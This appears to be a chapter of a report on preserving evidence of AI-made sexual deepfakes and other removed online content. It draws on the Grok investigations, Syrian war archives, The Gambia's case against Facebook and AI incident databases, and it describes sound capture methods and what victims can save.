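On 26 January, the Commission opened a formal investigation into whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok to its platform, and whether X sent the required risk report before doing so (European Commission, *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). The main evidence is therefore paperwork, and the Commission planned to gather more evidence through information requests, interviews and inspections (Law Society Gazette, *X faces probe over Grok roll-out in EU*).

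Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports mentioned or assessed Grok. One of them classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". X can argue that Grok is a separate service, but Vergnolle concludes that it is either part of X or a related system that X had to assess. If X cannot produce an assessment despite the retention order, the Commission can more safely conclude that nobody wrote one. That inference is weaker for documents from before 8 January, which X might have lawfully discarded.

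French authorities had acted first, on 2 January, after two members of parliament raised the matter. By March, French prosecutors suspected that Musk had encouraged the controversy to inflate X's value, according to a Le Monde article that Vergnolle cites. Investigators would need private messages and financial records to test that suspicion, because counting images cannot establish or rule out a motive.

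Britain's regulator Ofcom opened an investigation of X on 12 January, and California's attorney general opened one of xAI on 14 January. Malaysia and Indonesia blocked Grok, which limited access for residents there but did not preserve evidence. India's electronics ministry demanded that X remove unlawful content and report on Grok's safeguards, according to *Undressed Images Spur Regulators*. India's 180-day rule required X to keep a picture taken down in early January until at least early July.

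Private claims need evidence about particular people. IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* mentions a lawsuit by Ashley St. Clair, who has a child with Musk, and a class action in California. *Child sexual abuse survivor alleges Elon Musk’s AI chatbot used photos* (Robins-Early, 2026) reports that in September a survivor alleged Grok had used photographs of her to generate new illegal images. Musk has denied knowing of "any naked underage images" from Grok. Testing her allegation would require xAI's training data or generation records, which no outside sample of X posts contains.

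Journalists and child-protection groups still find material by searching for it themselves. In June, WIRED found sexual deepfakes of famous women on Grok's website. xAI quietly removed them after the magazine asked about them, so WIRED's record is now the public evidence of them. In September, the Canadian Centre for Child Protection reported that Grok had enabled users to make child sexual abuse material. *X continues to host CSAM content* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that a separate New York Times experiment found people still sharing such material on X, including images that authorities had already flagged.

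### What survives in each layer

| Layer | What outsiders recorded | What X or xAI may still hold | What is missing or unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Item | Samples of 20,000 to 525,000 images | Files from removed posts | Most individual victims' pictures |
| Metadata | Posting dates and requesters' public accounts | Account details and login records | Login records that expired before anyone asked for them |
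| Spread | Numbers of images | Views and shares on X | How many people saw each image, and copies elsewhere |
| Generation record | Public requests in AI Forensics' collection | Prompts, input photographs, model versions and settings | Most private use of the app and website |
| Decision record | The check of 101 images on 15 January | Complaints, removals and internal discussions | Why and when X removed a particular post |

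Early sampling preserved good evidence of the scale, but it would help few of the people shown. A woman whose photograph Grok altered once during the 11 days had about a 1 in 230 chance of appearing in the Center for Countering Digital Hate's sample. Her chance of appearing in the Times's 525,000 images was better, perhaps 1 in 8, but the Times may not have kept the images it classified. If she took no screenshot and X has since deleted the file, she may be unable to show what the altered image looked like.

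Unlike Dana, she can tell which tool made her picture. The developer's own account posted these images, usually under the requests that produced them. Anyone who saved the whole thread had the prompt, the requester's account, the original photograph and the output together. This was possible only because the abuse was public, and the same threads exposed the women to everyone else on X.

The Commission's order probably worked best for preserving the decision records, which outsiders had almost no other way to get. It could not recover anything that X had deleted before 8 January.

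Outsiders who collected evidence also took legal risks. Musk had sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate in 2023 over its collection of data from X. A court dismissed the case, and an appeal was pending in January 2026, according to Conger and colleagues. *Saturday Rewind* (Klasfeld, 2026) reports that the US Secretary of State, Marco Rubio, separately sanctioned the group's head, Imran Ahmed. The research group AlgorithmWatch had been studying AI-made sexual images on X more widely, but X blocked the work, according to Marsh's *Sexualized images on X*.

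## What have human-rights investigators learned about content that platforms remove?

The groups that copied Grok's images in January 2026 saved the posts before analysing them. Human-rights investigators had learned to work that way from the war in Syria, after YouTube removed footage they needed. They have also gone to court to obtain removed posts that a platform had kept, with mixed results.

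### Syrian war footage on YouTube

After the 2011 uprising, Syrians filmed the violence around them and posted it online, often from places that foreign journalists could not reach. Hadi al-Khatib founded the Syrian Archive in 2014 to copy this material. Kayyali (2022) writes in *Digital Memory, Evidence, and Social Media* that people who had filmed the war kept telling al-Khatib that they had lost cameras full of pictures, or that Facebook had suspended their pages. The archive is now part of Mnemonic, an organisation based in Germany that also runs archives for Yemen, Sudan and Ukraine.

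In August 2017, YouTube announced that it was using machine learning to find and remove extremist videos, and Syrian footage immediately began to disappear. The New Arab put the loss at hundreds of thousands of videos, all removed without notice. Software that looks for extremist violence can easily confuse an execution video posted by the killers as propaganda with the same video posted by a witness as proof. But CNN's *YouTube and Syria* (2017) shows a removed video that had no graphic content, from Airwars, a group that monitors civilian casualties. YouTube also suspended the account of Eliot Higgins, who founded the investigative group Bellingcat, after flagging videos he had posted years earlier.

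Edwards pointed out at the time, in *YouTube Removals Threaten Evidence and the People that Provide it*, that only the people who had posted or curated the videos could challenge the removals. Civilians under siege and citizen journalists facing death threats could not easily do so, and anyone who had since died could not do so at all. The Syrian Archive's copies helped in a way its founder may not have planned, because the archive could compare them with what was still on YouTube, list the missing videos and press for their return.

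Human Rights Watch's 2020 study *Video Unavailable* reports that Mnemonic had by then helped get 650,357 items reinstated on social media, but TRT World calls the restored videos only a fraction of what YouTube deleted. Some videos came back with an age restriction.

The copies were just as useful when a platform did not restore a video. In July 2019 Nick Waters, an investigator at Bellingcat, found an unusually clear video of a 2015 airstrike in Yemen. It showed the bomb falling, the children it killed, and enough of the landscape to work out the location. The video had been online for several years, but when Waters tried to watch it again the next day, it was gone. He could not get a copy from YouTube. In 2020 he learned that Mnemonic's Yemeni Archive had saved one.

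### What had gone by 2020

Between January 2007 and February 2020, Human Rights Watch reports linked to at least 5,396 posts on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube to support allegations of abuse. When the organization checked the links in April 2020, the content behind at least 619 of them was no longer available.

| Collection | Items saved or cited | No longer online | Share gone |
|---|---|---|---|
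| Syrian Archive, YouTube videos | 1,748,358 | 361,061 | 20.7% |
| Syrian Archive, tweets | 1,039,566 | 121,178 | 11.7% |
| Yemeni Archive, YouTube videos | 444,199 | 61,236 | 13.8% |
| Yemeni Archive, tweets | 192,998 | 15,860 | 8.2% |
| Posts cited by Human Rights Watch | 5,396 | 619 | 11.5% |

The study's methodology section describes the 619 posts as "removed", but according to a later passage, some users had probably deleted their posts or made them private, and error messages such as "Video unavailable" rarely gave the reason. Mnemonic's figures have the same limitation. They also exclude any video that YouTube had removed and then restored, so they understate how much content disappeared at some point.

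The Human Rights Watch figure is the smallest count but perhaps the most worrying, because an investigator had already judged each of the 5,396 posts important enough to cite. Mnemonic, by contrast, copies material in bulk before anyone knows whether it will matter. Human Rights Watch had not systematically saved the posts it cited. It reports that it asked the three companies for access to the missing ones and did not get it. It then began building its own archive.

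All five counts cover only posts that somebody found while they were online. YouTube removed 6.1 million videos in the first three months of 2020. Automated systems flagged 93.4% of these, and YouTube took down about half of the flagged videos before any user had watched them. That comes to about 2.8 million videos that no outsider could have saved. Most had nothing to do with war, since only 11.4% of all removals were for violent or graphic content and 37% were for spam, misleading content or scams. Nobody outside the company can say how many were evidence of a crime.

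### How investigators work around removals

For the same study, Human Rights Watch interviewed 28 people, including police officers, UN-mandated investigators, journalists and archivists. One European police officer who investigates war crimes said that missing content had become "a daily part of my work experience". He and a colleague use a system to save everything they find. It downloads the page, records the time, and adds a cryptographic hash and a digital signature. If an item looks important, they also ask the platform to preserve it along with the account data.

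When investigators arrive after a post has been removed, they look for traces of it. The officer said that people who saw a post usually mention it elsewhere, which tells him what to request from the company. A post that a filter blocks at upload leaves no such trace, so he may have no case to pursue.

Others search for surviving copies of removed content. Bellingcat had used online photographs and videos to link a Russian missile launcher to the destruction of Malaysia Airlines Flight MH17 over Ukraine in 2014. When lawyers later asked for this material, Bellingcat found that much of it had gone offline and had to spend a significant amount of time tracking down other copies. The US-led coalition fighting Islamic State once asked Airwars for a deleted video showing civilian harm from one of the coalition's own strikes, and Airwars happened to have saved it.

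International investigators also lack police powers, and platforms turn down their requests when no court order or subpoena supports them. The International Criminal Court (ICC), which tries people for war crimes and genocide when national courts do not, sometimes asks the police in a member country to obtain an order on its behalf. Two investigators said that a saved copy of a post was not enough because they also needed the platform's data on who had posted it.

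### Turning a post into evidence

A saved video still has to hold up when an opposing lawyer questions it. The *Berkeley Protocol*, the UN guide to online investigations, explains how to prepare for those questions, with each main step addressing a different objection.

| Step | What the investigator does | What an opponent could otherwise argue |
|---|---|---|
| Identification | Plans and records the searches, and looks for material that could clear a suspect | The investigator picked only what fitted the accusation |
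| Collection | Saves the page, the media file, the web address and the time, and calculates a hash | The post never existed, or the investigator altered it |
| Preservation | Stores the original untouched, works on copies and logs who handles it | Somebody changed or swapped the file later |
| Verification | Checks the source, the metadata and what the video shows | Somebody staged the scene, or filmed it at another place or time |
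| Documentation | Writes down each action and the reason for it | Nobody can test how the investigator reached the conclusion |

Verification takes the most detective work. In April 2015 a channel linked to Yemen's Houthi forces posted a silent video of objects parachuting down and exploding in the air. Human Rights Watch matched landmarks in the video to satellite images and a three-dimensional model of the terrain, which placed the attack in the village of al-Shaaf. The parachutes and explosions matched a manufacturer's videos of the CBU-105, an American cluster weapon. US policy allowed the use of such weapons only where no civilians were known to be present, but people lived in this area. In June 2016 the US State Department suspended new deliveries to Saudi Arabia, partly because of this evidence. The video is no longer on YouTube.

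Online video first played a key role in triggering an ICC case in August 2017, when the court issued an arrest warrant for Mahmoud al-Werfalli, a Libyan commander. It accused him of murder over the killing of 33 people in seven incidents around Benghazi. The warrant relied largely on seven videos posted on social media, some by his own unit. YouTube had quickly removed a video of one of the killings, according to Edwards. The case could proceed because investigators were following the crimes as they happened and had saved the videos they needed. That is unusual for the ICC, which normally starts work long after the events.

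The ICC issued a second arrest warrant in July 2018, but gunmen killed al-Werfalli in 2021 before any trial, so the court never decided whether the videos could support a conviction. An ICC arrest warrant requires only reasonable grounds to believe that the suspect committed a crime.

Online video has supported convictions in national courts. In 2017 a Swedish court sentenced Haisam Omar Sakhanh, a Syrian asylum seeker, to life in prison for war crimes. A video showed him taking part in the execution of seven captured soldiers in 2012. The New York Times had published the video in 2013, so investigators did not have to depend on the original poster. Human Rights Watch knew of at least ten convictions involving images shared on social media, all for crimes linked to the wars in Syria and Iraq.

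### The Gambia's attempt to get Facebook's removed posts

In 2017 Myanmar's army killed and raped members of the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority, burned their homes, and forced more than 700,000 of them to flee to Bangladesh. Officials and soldiers had used Facebook to spread hatred of the Rohingya. In 2018 Facebook removed hundreds of accounts and pages connected with the military. The first ones it removed, that August, had almost 12 million followers. Facebook concluded that the military secretly ran some pages with innocent names, such as "Beauty and Classic" and "Let's Laugh Casually".

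Facebook kept the posts it removed, though the public could no longer see them. It routinely keeps removed content in case a user successfully appeals, and the Independent Investigative Mechanism for Myanmar (IIMM), a UN body that gathers evidence, had asked it to retain some of the material.

In November 2019 The Gambia brought a genocide case against Myanmar at the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN court that settles disputes between countries. In June 2020 it asked a US federal court to make Facebook hand over the removed material under 28 U.S.C. 1782, which lets courts order evidence for use in foreign and international proceedings. The Gambia wanted the accounts' public and private content, and Facebook's records of how it had worked out who ran them.

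Facebook objected under the Stored Communications Act of 1986. The police use this law to request preservation, but it also forbids communication services from disclosing the contents of messages in "electronic storage", with a few exceptions. The Act defines that phrase to include storage "for purposes of backup protection". The law therefore barred Facebook from giving The Gambia the copies it kept after closing accounts if those copies were backups, but not otherwise.

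In September 2021 Magistrate Judge Zia Faruqui ruled mostly for The Gambia. The judge reasoned that the removed content Facebook still held was not a backup, because Facebook had destroyed the original. According to a summary by the law firm Sidley, a company that removes posts for breaking its rules is also not acting as a carrier of people's messages, the role the Act was written to cover. Much of the material had been public, and the Act allows disclosure with the author's consent. In a passage quoted by ASIL, the judge wrote that withholding the content would waste a chance "to understand how disinformation begat genocide".

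Judge James Boasberg reversed part of that order in December. By then Facebook had agreed to hand over public posts and their metadata, so the remaining dispute concerned private pages and messages. In *Republic of the Gambia v. Facebook, Inc* (2021), the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia held that these were backups, because in ordinary English a backup is a copy kept in case of loss, whether or not the original survives. Boasberg also reasoned that if removal ended the protection, Facebook could close anyone's account and then give that person's private messages to the government or anybody else.

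That argument is hard to rebut, but accepting it left The Gambia without messages that might have shown what officials intended. Boasberg refused to reconsider in March 2022 (Mealey's, 2022), and the two sides settled part of their remaining dispute in January 2023 (Mealey's, 2023).

The IIMM did better by asking Facebook directly, and by December 2021 it had received about 1.5 million pages in 13 batches. Faruqui had noted, however, that Facebook was giving the IIMM only limited public posts because of how the company read the consent exception. The IIMM also has no power to hold Myanmar responsible for genocide.

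On 19 November 2026, the International Court of Justice (ICJ) ruled by nine votes to six in *The Gambia v. Myanmar* (2026) that Myanmar had committed genocide. *The ICJ Has Ruled on Myanmar’s Genocide. What About Facebook?* (Solomon, 2026) reports that the judges examined a network of 43 Facebook pages linked to the military. Between July and December 2017, 36 of these pages published more than 10,000 items of hate speech. The court treated the campaign as part of the circumstantial evidence of genocidal intent, but decided by fourteen votes to one that the posts were not themselves direct incitement to genocide.

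The posts therefore helped to prove the case, but Facebook's sealed copies may not have been decisive, because Human Rights Watch, UN investigators and others had saved many military posts before Facebook removed them. The private messages remained unavailable, so nobody outside the company can say whether they would have changed the vote on incitement.

The same law would partly help Dana. The fake picture appeared in a public post, so an American platform that had kept it could probably show it to her lawyer. If Mark had instead sent it round in private messages, the platform could not have disclosed any copies it kept in a civil case unless the sender or a recipient agreed. The law gives companies more freedom to share account records with private parties than to share the contents of messages. Other American courts do not have to follow Boasberg's ruling, but no earlier court had decided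 the question, so company lawyers are likely to rely on it.

### The platforms' case, and the Oversight Board's

Companies give legal reasons for refusing access to removed content. Twitter told Human Rights Watch that the Stored Communications Act prevented it from sharing removed posts with anyone who could not get a warrant. This reason is less convincing for posts that had been public, and Facebook later agreed to give such posts to The Gambia. Facebook wrote that data-retention laws let it hold removed content only for a period that varied with the type of abuse. Human Rights Watch knew of cases in which Facebook had kept content for much longer than the 90 days it preserves data on request, and YouTube once restored a video after two years.

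Platforms also cannot easily tell which removed videos matter. As Edwards observes, YouTube may still have a video on its servers without knowing its value as evidence, while the investigators who could judge that cannot search for it. Waters understood what he had found only because he recognised dead children from other photographs, which a moderator with a few seconds for each video could not have done. Companies therefore have a good reason to keep material without trying to assess it, but keeping everything creates a privacy problem.

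Mnemonic itself takes that problem seriously. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, members of the US Congress asked social media companies to preserve potential evidence of war crimes. Kayyali, who worked for Mnemonic, warned against "indiscriminate preservation" because governments could obtain and misuse a large store of footage showing identifiable people. Kayyali wanted clear limits on retention, more openness about how long companies keep removed posts, and a way for the ICC and the UN to request them.

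Alexa Koenig, then head of the Human Rights Center at the University of California, Berkeley, suggested treating preservation and access differently. In Just Security's *Q&A on Court Ordering Facebook to Disclose Content on Myanmar Genocide*, she argued that more kinds of people should be able to ask a platform to keep content, because delay can destroy it. She thought access should probably stay limited to police and other legal investigators, because it harms privacy more than preservation does. Speaking just after Faruqui's order, she agreed that forcing companies to disclose what they keep might encourage them to keep less. Boasberg's ruling weakens that incentive, since a company can now store private messages without exposing them to every litigant.

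Meta's Oversight Board, a panel of outside experts that the company created to review its moderation decisions, has also pressed it to preserve evidence. In a case about a graphic video from Sudan, the Oversight Board (2022) urged Meta to prioritize an earlier recommendation for a policy on collecting, preserving and sharing evidence of violations of international law. The Board later recommended a protocol for preserving such evidence and sharing it with the appropriate authorities, in a case about a video of identifiable prisoners of war posted in October 2022 by a page documenting alleged crimes by Azerbaijan. After the Board ruled that Meta had wrongly removed posts about the Israel-Hamas war, one of its chairs said that some testimonies from the conflict could be important evidence of grave violations, according to The Forward's *Meta inappropriately removed content related to Israel-Hamas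 war, oversight board concludes*.

The Board's decisions on individual posts bind Meta, but its recommendations do not. In *Oversight Board recommendations*, Meta commits only to consider them and reply publicly within 60 days. Even after a favorable reply, Meta can take a long time to carry out a recommendation. In its report for the second half of 2025, Meta listed six of the Board's policy recommendations as complete and 34 as in progress, across all subjects. Investigators who want to rely on a preservation protocol need to know which posts it covers, how long Meta keeps them and who can apply.

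### Which lessons fit AI-made content

Myanmar is a closer parallel to deepfakes than Syria is. A Syrian video is valuable because it recorded a real event. A Myanmar military post describing Rohingya as animals is evidence of what officials published, how many people they reached and what they wanted, though it proves nothing about the Rohingya. Similarly, a deepfake of Dana can help to prove that somebody made and published a fake nude picture of her.

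Publishing an image can be part of a crime, including a war crime. In 2019 a Dutch court convicted a man of a war crime after he posed next to a corpse on a crucifix in Syria and posted the photograph on Facebook. Such a case depends on connecting the post to a person. In Myanmar, a copy of the Facebook page "Beauty and Classic" would have preserved its posts, but Facebook had the account data that could connect the page to the army. Outside archives are therefore a weaker substitute for the platform's records when a case concerns a deepfake from an anonymous account.

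The usual way of verifying war footage could mislead someone investigating an altered photograph. Matching the landmarks in Dana's picture to satellite images might correctly identify the beach where she spent her holiday, but it wouldn't show who altered the picture. Saving a hash and noting the time of capture work equally well for war footage and altered photographs.

The biggest difference is that the Syrian Archive succeeded when YouTube restored a video, whereas restoring a sexual deepfake would repeat the abuse. The same objection applies to the alternatives to removal that Koenig lists in Just Security's *Meta's Oversight Board Recommends Major Advance in International Accountability*, such as blurring graphic images or making posts harder to find. These suit war footage that the public has a reason to see, but Dana's colleagues could click through a blur. Restoration is still the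 right remedy when a platform mistakes a real video for a fake.

War archives copy far more than any court will use because nobody knows in advance which video will matter. If private groups copied sexual deepfakes on that scale, they would build large collections of abuse images, and copying images of children would usually be a crime. A victim's own case may need only one secure copy and the account records.

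Mnemonic also keeps its archives as a memorial, whether or not a court uses them. Many of the people who filmed the war wanted the world to remember it. But someone in Dana's position may reasonably want every copy of the picture destroyed as soon as her case is over.

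## How can outsiders record AI-enabled harms before the content disappears?

Anyone who wants evidence that doesn't depend on the platform has to copy the content while it is still online. Public collections of AI incidents rarely do this. They mostly store news reports about a harm and leave the image or recording wherever somebody posted it.

### What the incident databases keep

*From Incidents to Insights* (2025) says the AI Incident Database set out to improve safety through incident reporting, as aviation had done. Aviation investigators usually have the wreckage and the flight recorder, while the database and its counterpart AIAAIC (the AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies repository) draw primarily on news and trade media. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a third collection, which uses software to find incidents in news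 coverage. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) notes that such databases contain only what someone has reported publicly or volunteered.

One entry in the AI Incident Database concerns automated removals that allegedly obstructed investigations. It links to the Human Rights Watch study of missing war footage and reproduces more than 1,000 words of it. That text would survive if the organisation's website closed, but the entry contains none of the missing videos.

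The Political Deepfakes Incidents Database comes closer to preserving evidence. *Merging AI Incidents Research with Political Misinformation Research* (Walker, Schiff and Schiff, 2024) describes its record for each deepfake, which includes the web address, the text of the post, and the numbers of views, likes, comments and shares. The team also aims to keep a downloaded file for every entry. Coders note who shared the deepfake, whether that person presented it as real, and any sign that it is fake.

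| Collection | What it keeps | What survives if the post and the news story both disappear |
|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Copied text of reports, links, a structured summary | The journalists' account |
| OECD monitor | Summaries and links to news articles | The summary |
| AIAAIC | Descriptions and links | The description |
| Political Deepfakes Incidents Database | Link, file, engagement figures, coders' notes | The deepfake itself, if someone downloaded it in time |

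*Fit for Purpose?* (2025) reports that by 2025 the political database's analysts were checking five large platforms every week, using separate Democratic-leaning and Republican-leaning accounts. The study used the collection to test deepfake detectors, which would have been impossible with links alone. It also notes that the surrounding discussion and political context can be hard to retrieve later.

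The other databases have gaps even in their descriptions. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) compared the AI Incident Database with AIAAIC and found only six compatible fields. The AI Incident Database had no field for the country or sector affected, and AIAAIC recorded less detail about who was harmed. *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* (2025) lists the fields of both, and none is for the harmful file, its hash or the time of capture. Without a file to compare, an editor may count the same deepfake twice if two newspapers describe it differently.

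No published study seems to have measured how many of the databases' links are dead. The Pew Research Center found in 2024 that 38% of web pages from 2013 had disappeared within a decade, which gives some idea of the problem. The AI Incident Database is better protected than a list of links because it keeps the text and publishes weekly snapshots that anyone can download.

Dana's picture would probably appear in none of the four. No journalist wrote about it, and the database that stores deepfakes covers politics and excludes highly incendiary sexual or violent content. Walker and colleagues excluded such content because viewing it can cause psychological harm. That is sensible for an open collection, but it leaves the best-preserved public record of deepfakes without much of the abuse that the new takedown laws address.

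### Copying posts before anyone knows which will vanish

Researchers can avoid depending on the news by collecting a whole category of posts as they appear. *PoliTok-DE* (2025) did this for TikTok posts about two German elections, the 2024 Saxony state election and the 2025 federal election. Of the more than 930,000 posts collected, over 330,000 later disappeared, including 18.7% of the Saxony posts and 39.7% of the federal election posts.

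The researchers could also tell who had removed the missing posts. Creators had withdrawn about two thirds of them, and TikTok had removed the rest, roughly 110,000. TikTok's removals alone amounted to a far higher rate than the one it reports for its whole platform. These figures cover political posts of every kind, so they don't show how often TikTok removes AI-made content. An archive like this would let someone find out by classifying the saved videos and comparing how often TikTok removed AI-made videos and others.

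The team publishes the posts' identification numbers and gives deleted content to academics on request. This is a workable compromise because it avoids republishing posts that users regret while letting other researchers check the results. But it may conflict with TikTok's contract, because the team used TikTok's research tool as well as scraping, and the tool's terms require researchers to delete whatever it no longer returns.

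### A sound capture, step by step

Copying one post properly takes more care than most people expect. Suppose a trained support worker had opened Dana's link on Monday morning, before Dana reported the picture.

The worker would start by recording the full web address, the account's handle and the exact time, including the time zone. Some platforms also give each account a permanent number, which is worth recording because a user can change a handle in seconds.

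The next step is to save the page and its underlying files. A browser assembles a page from dozens of separate files, and printing it to a PDF loses many of them. Web-archiving software records each request the browser sends and each response it receives in a format called WARC (Web ARChive). A newer format, WACZ, packs those recordings with an index and hashes so that someone else can replay the page later without visiting the site. The recording includes the picture as the platform delivered it and details that a viewer never sees, such as the address of the image file.

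The picture in that recording may differ from the one the poster uploaded, because large platforms commonly recompress images. If so, the recorded picture's cryptographic hash will not match a file on Mark's laptop, even if he is guilty. Only the platform could have kept the uploaded file, so a preservation request is still necessary even with a good outside capture.

The worker then computes a cryptographic hash of every saved file and sends the hashes to an independent timestamping service. The service adds the time, signs the result and returns it, without receiving the picture. If Mark's lawyer suggests that Dana invented the post after hiring a lawyer, the timestamp shows that the file already existed that Monday.

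A timestamp doesn't show that the file came from the platform. A WARC recording is ordinary data, so a skilled forger could write one and have it timestamped. The encryption that protects web traffic doesn't solve this, because it leaves no signature from the website that an outsider could check afterwards. A second capture by someone with no connection to Dana would make forgery much less plausible, as would confirmation from the platform's logs.

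After that, the worker leaves the original files untouched, examines only copies, and logs everyone who opens or receives them, as the *Berkeley Protocol* recommends. At least one encrypted copy should be kept somewhere else, in case someone loses the laptop or closes the storage account. Two copies are probably enough, because each extra copy of an intimate picture could leak. The procedure is only for images of adults, because copying sexual images of children is usually a crime.

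Bellingcat's free Auto Archiver software automates much of this work. An investigator enters web addresses in a spreadsheet. The program downloads the media from each address, takes a screenshot, and can save a WACZ file, compute hashes and request a timestamp. It sends the files to storage the investigator chooses and writes the results in the spreadsheet. The software suits a team tracking hundreds of posts better than a victim recording one, because someone has to install it and keep it working as platforms change their pages.

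A screenshot is weak evidence compared with such a capture. Anyone can use a browser's developer tools to change the words, name or date on a page and then take a genuine screenshot of the altered version. Image generators can also fabricate a convincing post. A screenshot doesn't contain the server's response, so an expert has little to examine.

Dana was still right to take a screenshot. It shows how the post looked and gives the police a username and a date to include in a request to the platform. If the platform's records then confirm both, it matters much less that somebody could have faked the screenshot.

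### What public archives miss

Outsiders can use a public archive to get an independent copy of a page. The best-known archive is the Wayback Machine, run by the Internet Archive, a non-profit library in California. When someone submits a page's address, the archive makes its own copy and records the date. If that person is later accused of inventing the page, they can point to a copy made and stored by an organisation with no interest in the dispute.

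Submitting Dana's post to a public archive would be a serious mistake, because the archive would publish another copy of the picture. Public archives are suitable for material that people have a reason to keep seeing, such as a politician's deepfake, an advertisement for a nudify tool, the tool's terms of service, or a news report about an incident.

Web archives can't capture much of this material. Their crawlers normally visit without an account, so they record a login page instead of posts that only logged-in users can see. Videos and long comment threads often fail to save. Site owners can also ask the Internet Archive to exclude their pages, so the operator of a deepfake site could try to hide the site's history as well as its current content.

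Publishers increasingly block web archives, largely because they fear that AI companies will use archived copies to get around limits on scraping. Reddit restricted the Wayback Machine in August 2025, and The New York Times has blocked the Internet Archive's crawlers. These restrictions matter for incident databases, which depend heavily on news. If a newspaper corrects or withdraws a story about a deepfake and no archive has the earlier version, the text that a database editor copied may be the only public record of that version.

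Archives must also remove illegal content, and the authorities sometimes make mistakes about what is illegal. In 2019 the Internet Archive said that French authorities had wrongly identified more than 550 of its URLs as terrorist propaganda. The EU has since adopted a one-hour deadline for removing terrorist content, which would give a small library little time to check hundreds of binding orders.

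### A study that needed live sites

*The Backbone of Abuse* (Sarah Morgan, Hany Farid and Sophie Nightingale, September 2026) shows how much a record can contain without reproducing any abuse. The researchers wanted to identify the companies that keep deepfake sites running. They used keyword searches and Google Alerts to find 400 candidate addresses (Cole, *Internet Infrastructure Services Empower Deepfake Abuse, New Study Finds*, 2026). They examined the addresses between 5 February and 19 March 2026 and ruled out 312 (Novaknown, *Cloudflare, Google and Proton Helped Keep 38 Deepfake-Abuse Sites Running*, 2026). The remaining 88 sites hosted non-consensual AI-made imagery, and 38 of them were dedicated to it.

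Someone had to look at the sites to make that judgement. The researchers focused on recognisable celebrities, which helped them assess whether an image was fabricated, so the results may not apply to sites that mostly show people like Dana, whom strangers would not recognise.

The team used public lookup tools such as WHOIS, which shows who registered a web address, to identify the companies that provided each site's hosting, security certificates, advertising and email. Google supplied certificates for 31 of the 38 dedicated sites. Cloudflare accounted for 33 of 43 hosting identifications (a site could have more than one). The team estimated that most of the dedicated sites held thousands of abusive files and more than a quarter held tens of thousands.

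If the sites had closed before February, a researcher could have reconstructed only part of this, using the public logs that permanently list most security certificates and the old registration records that some companies sell. But nobody could have opened the pictures to judge whether they were fake, or seen which advertising services the pages loaded. A lookup made after a seizure like CFake's can also mislead, because the address then leads to a law enforcement notice.

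The team could have reached its main findings with only a list of sites, dates, companies and approximate file counts, without keeping copies of any images. It is unclear from press coverage of the study whether the team kept any. Recording only such a list is a useful model for research on sexual deepfakes, but another team cannot re-examine the original judgements once the sites are gone.

Keeping the site names out of public view can also hinder investigations. Google told Cole that it could not investigate without the specific domains. Publishing them would send new viewers to the pictures, so it is better to give the list privately to the companies that can act on it.

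Such a list would also help investigators, because each company on it may hold records about the site's operator. But the list may omit the business that stores the files, because Cloudflare often passes traffic to another company's server while hiding that server's address. The team also found WordPress software on many of the sites, but anyone can install it without becoming a customer of the organisation that distributes it.

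The same approach works for nudify tools. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026) cites an audit of 85 such websites, 53 of which let customers sign in with Google. The sign-in records might connect an account to a tool after the tool has closed, but only if someone noted, while the site was still running, that it used Google sign-in.

Morgan wants service providers to stop supporting deepfake sites. That would reduce the harm quickly, but it could also destroy evidence in bulk. MrDeepFakes, a site with more than 650,000 users, closed in May 2025 after a service provider permanently cut it off. Its operators said data loss had made it impossible to continue. If that was true, records of who uploaded the videos may have been lost too. A provider that plans to end its service to such a site should first save what it lawfully can and tell the police.

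### What victims can save, and what it costs them

Victims are often the first to see a picture and have the least time to prepare. RAINN's *How To Report & Remove Non-Consensual Intimate Images (NCII) Online*, updated in May 2026, advises victims to save evidence before reporting to the platform, if they can do so safely. Besides screenshots and links, it suggests writing a short, plain-language account of who posted what, where, and when the victim found it. If the picture appears in several places, the victim should report each one separately. Reporting to the platform also creates another record.

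Saving the picture itself is useful even if the case never goes to court, because the victim can use the file to help platforms block the image. StopNCII.org, a free service for intimate images of adults, calculates a hash from the file on the victim's own device, and the picture never leaves it. A screenshot of the whole page is a poor substitute because it includes the text and borders around the picture. Someone who follows The Cyber Helpline's advice not to save explicit images avoids keeping a distressing file but may be unable to use StopNCII.org.

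Trying to get such images removed or obtain evidence can cause victims considerable distress. For *Platforms as Crime Scene, Judge, and Jury*, Qiwei, Kennon and colleagues (2025) interviewed 13 American adults who had tried to do so through platforms. Reporting forced them to engage with the abusive content again and fit what had happened into narrow categories, and platforms often rejected or ignored their requests. A sample of 13 can't show how common each problem is. The same study cites a survey in which fewer than 30% of adults who had reported such abuse to the police found it helpful, so a victim may go through all this and receive little help.

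RAINN suggests asking a trusted friend to help document and report the abuse. The friend can do some of the searching for the victim and may later be able to testify about what was online. But the victim has to let another person she knows see the picture, which may be what she fears.

Saving evidence before reporting also delays removal, because under the TAKE IT DOWN Act the platform's 48 hours begin only when it receives a valid request. Spending 20 minutes saving the page makes little difference, but if Dana cannot face the picture until after the weekend, it could stay online twice as long. A victim who finds the task too hard should report the picture at once, even though some evidence will probably disappear.

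### Contracts, bans and lawsuits

A victim who saves one page runs little risk of action by the platform, but researchers who save thousands may breach its terms, because most large platforms restrict automated collection. X's terms, as revised in November 2024, set damages of $15,000 for every million posts accessed in a day beyond the first million. At that rate, a team that repeated the 2022 capture of a full day of Twitter (375 million posts) without X's permission would owe roughly $5.6 million. The samples of Grok's images were far too small to trigger these damages, but X could still sue for breach of its other terms.

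American courts have given collectors some protection. In 2022 an appeals court found that the data company hiQ probably did not violate the federal anti-hacking law by scraping public LinkedIn profiles. But LinkedIn later won its breach-of-contract claim, and hiQ accepted a $500,000 judgment. In January 2024 another court held that Meta's terms did not bar the company Bright Data from scraping public data while logged out.

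Logging in increases the legal risk because the collector has agreed to the platform's terms and is using an account that those terms govern. But it is often the only way to see the content, and an outsider who stays logged out sees much less of what users see.

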